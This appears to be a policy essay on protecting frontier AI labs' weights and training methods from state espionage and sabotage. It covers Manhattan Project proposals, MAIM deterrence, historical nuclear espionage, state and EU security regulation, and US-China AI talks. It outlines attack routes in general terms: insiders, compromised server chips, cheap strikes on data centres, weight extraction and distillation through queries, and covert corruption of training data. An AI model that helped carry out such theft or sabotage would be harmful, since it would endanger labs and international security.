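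A Manhattan Project for AI could also vet people far more thoroughly than a company can. Harris and Harris would have investigators check researchers' travel and family ties abroad, monitor their communications and inspect their personal phones. They have a low opinion of ordinary government clearances, which are slow and can miss a criminal record in another county. They would use faster private checks, and an executive order that let labs hire and dismiss people based on the results. They would also expand a scheme that helps national laboratories employ foreigners. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that vetted staff could then expect controls like those the NSA adopted after Edward Snowden's leaks, when it began to require two people to approve sensitive actions and treated every insider as a possible risk.

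Classification would strengthen the legal penalties. A lab employee who steals secrets can already face prosecution, as Linwei Ding did, but prosecutors have to prove that the information was a trade secret, which means showing that it had economic value and that the company took reasonable steps to protect it. They wouldn't have to prove this for classified information. However, the government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it. Research that a lab did outside the programme would stay under trade secret law.

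The physical site may matter most. Harris and Harris want new data centres far from cities, on isolated networks, with cleared staff and components from trusted suppliers. Their first reason is the risk of sabotage. They toured a working AI data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom thought a strike costing less than $20,000 could disable key equipment. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months. The facility had cost about $2 billion, and a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

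Sabotage of this kind can lead to theft. If a rival wrecks the only data centre that can keep spies out, the project has to stop or move to a less secure one, where the rival can steal the weights. Harris and Harris conclude that a country in a race can't protect its weights without also protecting its buildings. They concede that this wouldn't hold if both countries only wanted to stop each other, because a country in no hurry could lock its weights away until the repairs were done.

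Merging the labs would also give spies fewer targets. Suppose four labs hold much the same secrets, and a rival has an independent 0.3 chance of stealing them from each. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. A single project with defences no better than theirs would reduce this to 0.3. The real improvement would be smaller, because the rival could assign all its best people to the one remaining target. The benefit also depends on the labs merging, which contracts with competing companies wouldn't achieve.

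Much of the evidence for this case is hard to check. Gladstone's sources are mostly anonymous, and Harris and Harris redacted many of the details an outside engineer would need to judge the attacks they describe. They also advise readers to assume that China already has every algorithmic secret in the American labs. If that is true, a public call for a Manhattan Project could endanger few existing secrets, but it could still endanger those the labs discover next, which the project would exist to protect.

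### What the project would give away

A Manhattan Project for AI would signal that the US government thought AGI was worth an extraordinary effort. Todd's Chinese contacts had little idea what would make Beijing take AGI seriously, but one suggested that such a project might. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a rough research note that Forethought released in December 2024, argues that centralising development would probably make weights harder for China to steal but might also prompt China to try harder. Which effect is larger depends on how good the new defences are and how soon they arrive.

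The security protections would take time to put in place. According to Harris and Harris, several teams had studied whether engineers could upgrade an existing data centre to the necessary standard, and their preliminary answer was no. One reason is that computers leak information through electromagnetic signals, so the servers have to stand well away from the walls, which requires a different building. Another is the supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. An attacker who controlled these chips could get into the server. Some other components come only from China, and moving their production would take years.

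A delay of this kind left the lab in the contest model worse off for three years. Harris and Harris want construction to start at once, before politicians agree on a national project. That would shorten the dangerous period, especially if the government built first and publicized the project later. But a programme that needed large appropriations from Congress couldn't stay secret for long.

The project would also need people it couldn't easily vet. The original Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers, according to AI Frontiers. An AI project wouldn't have to build uranium plants, so its research staff could be tiny by comparison, but it would still need builders, electricians, guards and suppliers, any of whom could give a spy a way in. The researchers would be harder to vet. By one measure, almost half of the world's top AI researchers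 originally came from China. The project could hardly do without them, and background checks on many of them might prove impossible to complete.

Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, replied that the highest security level doesn't require a whole organisation to work in isolation, because most lab work doesn't need direct access to the full frontier model's weights. Only small groups would have to accept the strictest rules.

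Nevo's answer works for weights but not for training methods. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times more efficient. Many of the people who know such insights would be outside the small group with access to the weights. The project could isolate them too, but then Ball's objection would apply again. The project would therefore probably lose much more talent by protecting methods than by protecting weights.

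Selling the models would create another opening. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody knows how to put an AI system on the internet and be certain that users can't extract sensitive information from it, including its weights. Researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A project that kept its models to itself would avoid this risk, but the Gladstone plan relies on sales to repay investors. The project could protect its best model by selling only weaker ones, but customers could still distil those.

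### Spying as the first step towards sabotage

Instead of copying the technology, a rival might want to stop America from getting it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state couldn't tolerate another state coming close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state building it could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control, so other states would try to disable the project before it succeeded.

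A rival country would start by spying on the project to learn what it was doing and where. Insiders or hackers could then covertly corrupt the training data or degrade the model. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power systems, strike the data centres with missiles, or threaten something else that America valued. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

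*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would invite espionage. It describes a compound in the American desert, full of chips that the government had diverted from other uses and staffed partly by Chinese nationals, because many leading researchers are Chinese. Satellites would spot it easily. Putting the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The paper, which Eric Schmidt co-wrote, appeared only two months after his think tank had recommended programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

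On this view, making the project harder to spy on could be dangerous, because a rival that couldn't see inside might assume the worst and attack sooner. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want agreements against fortifying data centres, and inspections so that governments needn't rely on espionage alone. But they also want labs to keep weights away from terrorists and rogue states, and a lab can't easily leave a gap that only Beijing's spies can use. Inspections are a better answer, because an inspector can see what a project is doing without taking a copy of the weights.

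This form of deterrence also depends on considerable alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack has to be common knowledge. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as a weakness, because somebody important may never get the message, and adds that progress in hardware and methods would probably make any such standoff temporary. The labs face a more immediate problem. To convince Beijing that Washington would sabotage a Chinese superintelligence project, American officials would have to explain why superintelligence was worth sabotaging, which would mean deliberately raising its perceived value.

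### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, the assumptions needed for a race to superintelligence to make sense: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. China would then regard an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could get into the project, China could keep pace and the race would gain America little. Better security would make this less likely, but if the spies couldn't get in, China might attack.

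Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but in that case America would have no Chinese project to race against.
- America might conceal how far it had got, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win, and so have no reason to attack, but that requires a very close race, with no spare time for safety.

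Their answer to the first possibility is too quick. An American official could want to race now because China might recognize the importance of AI later and catch up fast. But such an official should try above all to avoid alerting China, and calling the effort a Manhattan Project would work against that.

They also use a small game to explain why restraint might hold. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9. With these numbers, even a suspicious government should hold back. But an announced American race brings p close to zero for China, and racing becomes its best choice. Spying can help if it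 lets each country confirm that the other has no secret project.

The payoffs are invented, so the one-in-nine threshold means nothing in itself. Some experimental evidence does suggest that belief in a decisive prize makes people aggressive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would require cutting short the government's usual procedures. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in an exercise risk nothing, and real leaders might be much more careful.

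### Why a rival might not attack

China's leaders may doubt that superintelligence is possible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and see no sign yet that China is determined to race toward it. This fits the evidence that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy. Such doubt would make a missile strike on the project very unlikely, but it would do less to prevent theft, because a government can spend a few million dollars on hackers without being convinced that superintelligence is possible.

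Fear of retaliation would have a similarly uneven effect. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They add that leaders risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly improving very quickly. But a state has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong without any interference, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure. To address this, Harris and Harris want defences good enough that America could at least identify the attacker.

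An attack might also fail. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and the project could keep copies of its weights elsewhere. They also point out that AI capabilities are hard to count, unlike planes or missiles. A rival might strike too early to matter or realise too late that it should have struck, and that uncertainty would give it a reason to send more spies.

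Harris and Harris instead think that sabotage is just as likely if private companies develop superintelligence on their own, since a rival would fear the result whoever owned it. They are right that the technology would alarm a rival either way, but "just as likely" is probably too strong. A company with a new product might dominate a market, whereas a government that calls its programme a race for AGI has declared a strategic purpose. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the rival seeing that purpose. If Beijing already assumes that Washington would take over any decisive model, the difference between a government project and a private one is small.

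### What happened with the atomic bomb

Secrecy did not keep Soviet agents out of the original Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British mission, had passed security vetting. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist there, volunteered to help the Soviets. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

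Withholding research results may have misled German scientists, but it also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he looked through Western journals and noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. He inferred, without help from spies, that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. His letter wasn't the first warning, because Soviet intelligence had obtained British documents on the bomb the previous year.

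An AI project would start with far fewer secrets than the Manhattan Project did. Flyorov had to infer that a bomb programme existed, while anyone can use a frontier model and read that more computing power tends to make the next one better. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) says that AI's main developers, investments and intellectual property are already in private hands. A government that began now would be trying to close off an industry whose former employees and published papers are spread around the world. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that attempts to lock up AGI knowledge would probably fail and would slow American progress, and favours an open, civilian programme like Apollo instead.

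If AI researchers stopped publishing, foreign intelligence services would learn less from it than they could from the halt in nuclear fission publications in 1942, because AI labs already keep their best methods to themselves. Those services would more easily notice well-known researchers disappearing to a remote site.

Stolen AI technology could also become useful sooner than the stolen atomic bomb design did. Soviet scientists who had the American design still needed years to produce the plutonium, whereas a thief with stolen model weights and enough chips could run the model almost immediately. A stolen training method is closer to the bomb design because it would take longer to put to use.

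### How much depends on the design

A programme of funding and contracts would draw the most attention from foreign intelligence relative to its protection if it followed the commission's proposal, which had an alarming name but no security requirements. The Genesis Mission carries some of the same risk. The arguments about sabotage apply only weakly to this design, because several companies selling competing products look less like a bid for domination than a secret compound does, and a rival would have to disable all of them. The government could make the design much better by funding only companies that meet strict security requirements.

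A joint classified programme would offer the best chance of protecting model weights from a determined state, but it would also give a rival the clearest target for sabotage. How well it prevented spying would depend heavily on how it treated the labs outside it. If those labs kept doing similar research under their old security, a spy could steal the methods from them instead.

Full state control would add legal authority but little technical protection, because a joint programme could use the same buildings, guards and counterintelligence officers. It would probably lose more researchers, especially if the government took over the labs against their wishes. State control need not signal a race, though. Taking over a bankrupt lab to run it as a public service would give Beijing less cause for alarm than seizing a successful one to win a contest. But the language of survival can easily return,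 as it does when Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction.

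## Ways to protect labs with less race rhetoric

Governments can protect AI labs without calling AI a race for survival. They could help the labs quietly, justify regulating them in terms of risk, offer similar support to every strategically important company, or present AI as a danger to all countries.

It is too late to hide that the labs are valuable. Anyone abroad can pay to use a frontier model, and since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, anyone can look up what investors think the company is worth. But a share price reflects expected profits and doesn't show which unreleased project matters most, who understands a new training method, or what Washington would do with a breakthrough. Officials can still avoid revealing those details.

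For the famous labs, this also weakens the case for discretion. Softer language would matter mainly for obscure suppliers, the labs' unreleased work, and policies that alarm tends to produce, such as sales bans.

### Quiet defence

Governments could help protect AI labs without announcing that a model could decide a war. An intelligence agency that saw hackers preparing to attack a lab could warn a few employees with security clearances. Other officials could help check job candidates, and government scientists could test unreleased models and give the results only to the company.

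The US government already works with AI labs in some of these ways. In 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency began testing, in a classified setting, whether Anthropic's Claude would reveal knowledge useful for building nuclear weapons. The June 2026 presidential memorandum also offers willing labs threat intelligence and help with vetting. Hanania's argument for not alerting China supports this approach, and Feith wants labs to get some of the same help.

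Protecting labs without publicity still leaves visible traces, such as job advertisements for staff with security clearances. A leaked briefing could do more harm than a public speech, because foreign analysts may dismiss a speech as lobbying but would take a classified assessment seriously. Officials could limit the damage from a leak by briefing labs on how attackers work and leaving out how valuable the government thinks the models are.

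The main objection is that legislatures rarely fund fixes for problems that don't alarm them. Werner opposes race rhetoric but concedes that presenting AI as an existential competition with China is "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning bipartisan support for government resources. Werner adds that hostile rhetoric about China also made spending on climate possible.

This objection is weak for the cheaper measures. The American intelligence budget exceeds $100 billion a year, and congressional committees already settle its details largely in secret. Two hundred extra counterintelligence officers at $300,000 each would cost $60 million, less than 0.1% of the budget. The objection is much stronger for shielded data centres, which could cost billions and would be hard to fund without a public argument. But two years of public alarm haven't got them funded either.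 Werner's point explains why people who want government money talk about China, but it doesn't show that the money will go to security.

Quiet defence is still possible in late 2026, and a famous lab needs warnings about specific hackers as much as an unknown one does. The larger weakness of quiet defence is that outsiders can't tell whether it is working, and labs can decline the help without facing public pressure to accept it.

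### Ordinary regulation

A government can require labs to protect their models for the same reason that it requires chemical plants to lock up toxic chemicals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks allows more sustainable and cooperative policies than identifying threats. A rule about risk can become routine, whereas emergency measures depend on people continuing to feel threatened.

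California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes this approach. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against outsiders and its own staff. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a lab could comply by describing modest defences and maintaining them. It also doesn't require developers to describe how they secure their training methods, which may be easier to steal than weights.

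The law limits what a spy can learn from these documents by letting developers remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Even so, a candid document can help foreign intelligence services as well as customers and regulators. One example is Anthropic's admission that its safeguards don't cover the most sophisticated state attacks.

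SB 53's reporting rule is of limited use against espionage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign service that copied a model and studied it quietly might never trigger that part of the rule.

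New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators first passed in 2025 would have counted thefts of model weights as incidents if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

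The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on security. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Under the code, a company must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it expects, and then put suitable protections in place.

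The code also treats the theft of weights as a serious security breach, which companies should generally report to the EU's AI Office within five days. The public gets at most a summary of a company's framework, without details that would weaken its security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Judging by the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026, these rules have not yet produced defences that can stop a capable state. That isn't surprising, since legislators wrote the American laws mainly to prevent catastrophic accidents and misuse.

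Regulators could demand stronger security from AI labs without publishing more details about it, as they do with nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells power plants what kinds of attackers they must be able to repel, keeps the details secret, and stages mock assaults to test the plants. An AI regulator could do the same for hackers and planted insiders. But the nuclear rules don't require plants to withstand an attack by a foreign enemy, since the government treats defending against one as its own job. An AI law would probably need a similar division, with labs meeting a tested standard and the government helping with threats beyond it.

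Regulation depends very little on keeping rivals ignorant, so it is not too late to regulate. Politics is the bigger obstacle. Trump opposes strong regulation, and state governments can require labs to take security measures but can't provide the NSA's warnings.

### Support for any strategically important company

Under graduated support, the government would use the same criteria for every industry to decide how much help a company gets. It might consider how hard the company would be to replace, how much harm a theft could do, and whether foreign hackers were already interested. Thousands of companies could receive general advice and warnings, fewer would get a security assessment, and a small number would get a dedicated counterintelligence officer in return for accepting stricter duties. Feith's "counterintelligence threshold" is one version of this.

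*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School, makes a broader case for treating AI this way. It compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, which spread through the whole economy. The leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, but the essay calls it misleading to view competition between nations the same way. It advises governments to work with people who have detailed knowledge of the industry to find the weak points in their AI supply chains. The essay is mainly about countries other than America and China, and it doesn't discuss protecting labs from spies, but the survey it recommends would also help counterintelligence officers decide which suppliers to visit.

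If a programme gave 2,000 companies in biotechnology, chips, energy and AI the same basic help, a foreign intelligence service would learn almost nothing from seeing one of them join. But a leaked list of ten companies in the programme's top tier would show what the government considered most valuable. Officials would have to keep that list secret or include enough companies to make it uninformative.

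The United States tried something similar in 2013, when President Obama ordered the secretary of homeland security to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could cause a catastrophe and to notify its owners confidentially. The order excluded commercial information technology products and consumer information technology services, so it would have been a poor fit for a chatbot company. In October 2023 the heads of the domestic security services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published shared security principles for technology start-ups. They also warned forcefully about Chinese espionage at the same public event, so governments can easily combine general security help with alarm about a rival.

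AI's fame has weakened cross-industry security programmes less than the other approaches, because these programmes can reach suppliers that have no public product or share price. But frontier labs would need the most intensive help, and a programme that spread its officers across every industry might not have enough of them to provide it.

### A danger shared by all states

Governments could instead present AI as a threat to all humanity. This is still securitization, and it can sound more alarming than talk of a race, but it doesn't make another country the enemy. If Washington and Beijing both feared that terrorists might use a stolen model to build a biological weapon, each would have a reason to want the other's labs secure.

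Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, studied why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which examines attempts to control atomic energy (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. In Sears's account, macrosecuritization fails when fear of a rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. Three things influence which fear wins:

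- how stable the balance of power is
- how much influence domestic groups that talk about security have over their governments, and what those groups want
- what political leaders believe about the threats

A rival can discuss a common danger while stealing the technology that creates it. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Soviet agents had already obtained the American bomb design by then.

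The Biological Weapons Convention is a somewhat more hopeful case. States agreed to ban the weapons, but the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that governments first gave up their biological weapons because they judged that doing so served their own security, and negotiated the treaty afterwards. National self-interest could help with AI in the same way. If America secured its models against China, it would also keep them from terrorists, which would benefit China too.

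Rivalry may not fully explain these failures. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that nobody has successfully macrosecuritized nuclear weapons or climate change, but find the existing explanations unconvincing. They look instead at how people think about time, since calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, describes a different problem, that governments may come to depend on a technology before most people recognise its danger. The summary *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* says that when scientists invented the atomic bomb, leaders didn't agree that it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.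 By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. The summary argues that the same could happen with AI. Companies, investors and armed forces already depend on it, which makes drastic limits harder to agree on but would not prevent cooperation on security.

#### What America and China have discussed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI several times in 2026. Talks in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By the time Xi visited Washington in September, officials had held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the two countries' first AI dialogue, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. However, Biden's officials had already held a similar meeting with Chinese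 officials in Geneva in May 2024.

At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Agreeing on a name doesn't mean they agreed on what the technology threatens. The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

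Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

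Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The meeting was warm, but AI chips and export controls are among the unresolved disputes (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said in the same interview that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

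Bessent's remarks contain both narratives that Sears contrasts, and Sears's three conditions mostly favour the national one. China is close enough to the frontier for Americans to worry about losing their lead, and influential American companies and commissions describe AI as a contest. The third condition, leaders' beliefs, is the least settled. Trump called the danger to humanity a hoax in September and agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks later.

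#### Whether rivals could help protect each other's models

The topics Bessent described did not include model theft, and the incident channel would be an awkward place to discuss it. If a lab didn't know who had stolen its weights, alerting Beijing might let the thief know that the lab had noticed. The channel would be more useful if a criminal group had taken the model, because both governments would want to stop the group. Exchanging test methods is less risky. Sharing a test for hacking ability shows a rival which abilities American experts worry about, but it needn't reveal how a lab trained the model.

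This limited cooperation might survive a wider rivalry. Max points to trade and energy ties between the European Union and Russia, which continued for some time after political relations broke down. But Max expects practical cooperation to have little effect on how leaders see their rivals. An incident channel could work well for years while governments still order their spies to steal training methods.

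Werner's more ambitious proposal is to give other countries controlled access to frontier models that run on secure hardware. A government that could use a model legally would have less reason to steal its weights. But controlled access would do little to prevent distillation, and a government that wanted to modify the model or use it in secret would still want its own copy.

Werner thinks the case for cooperation grows stronger if nobody can fully secure the weights, and the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that nobody can yet. The shared-danger approach is therefore still an option for testing, accidents and theft by criminals, but controlled access on the scale Werner proposes would require Washington to offer China the kind of technology it has spent four years restricting.
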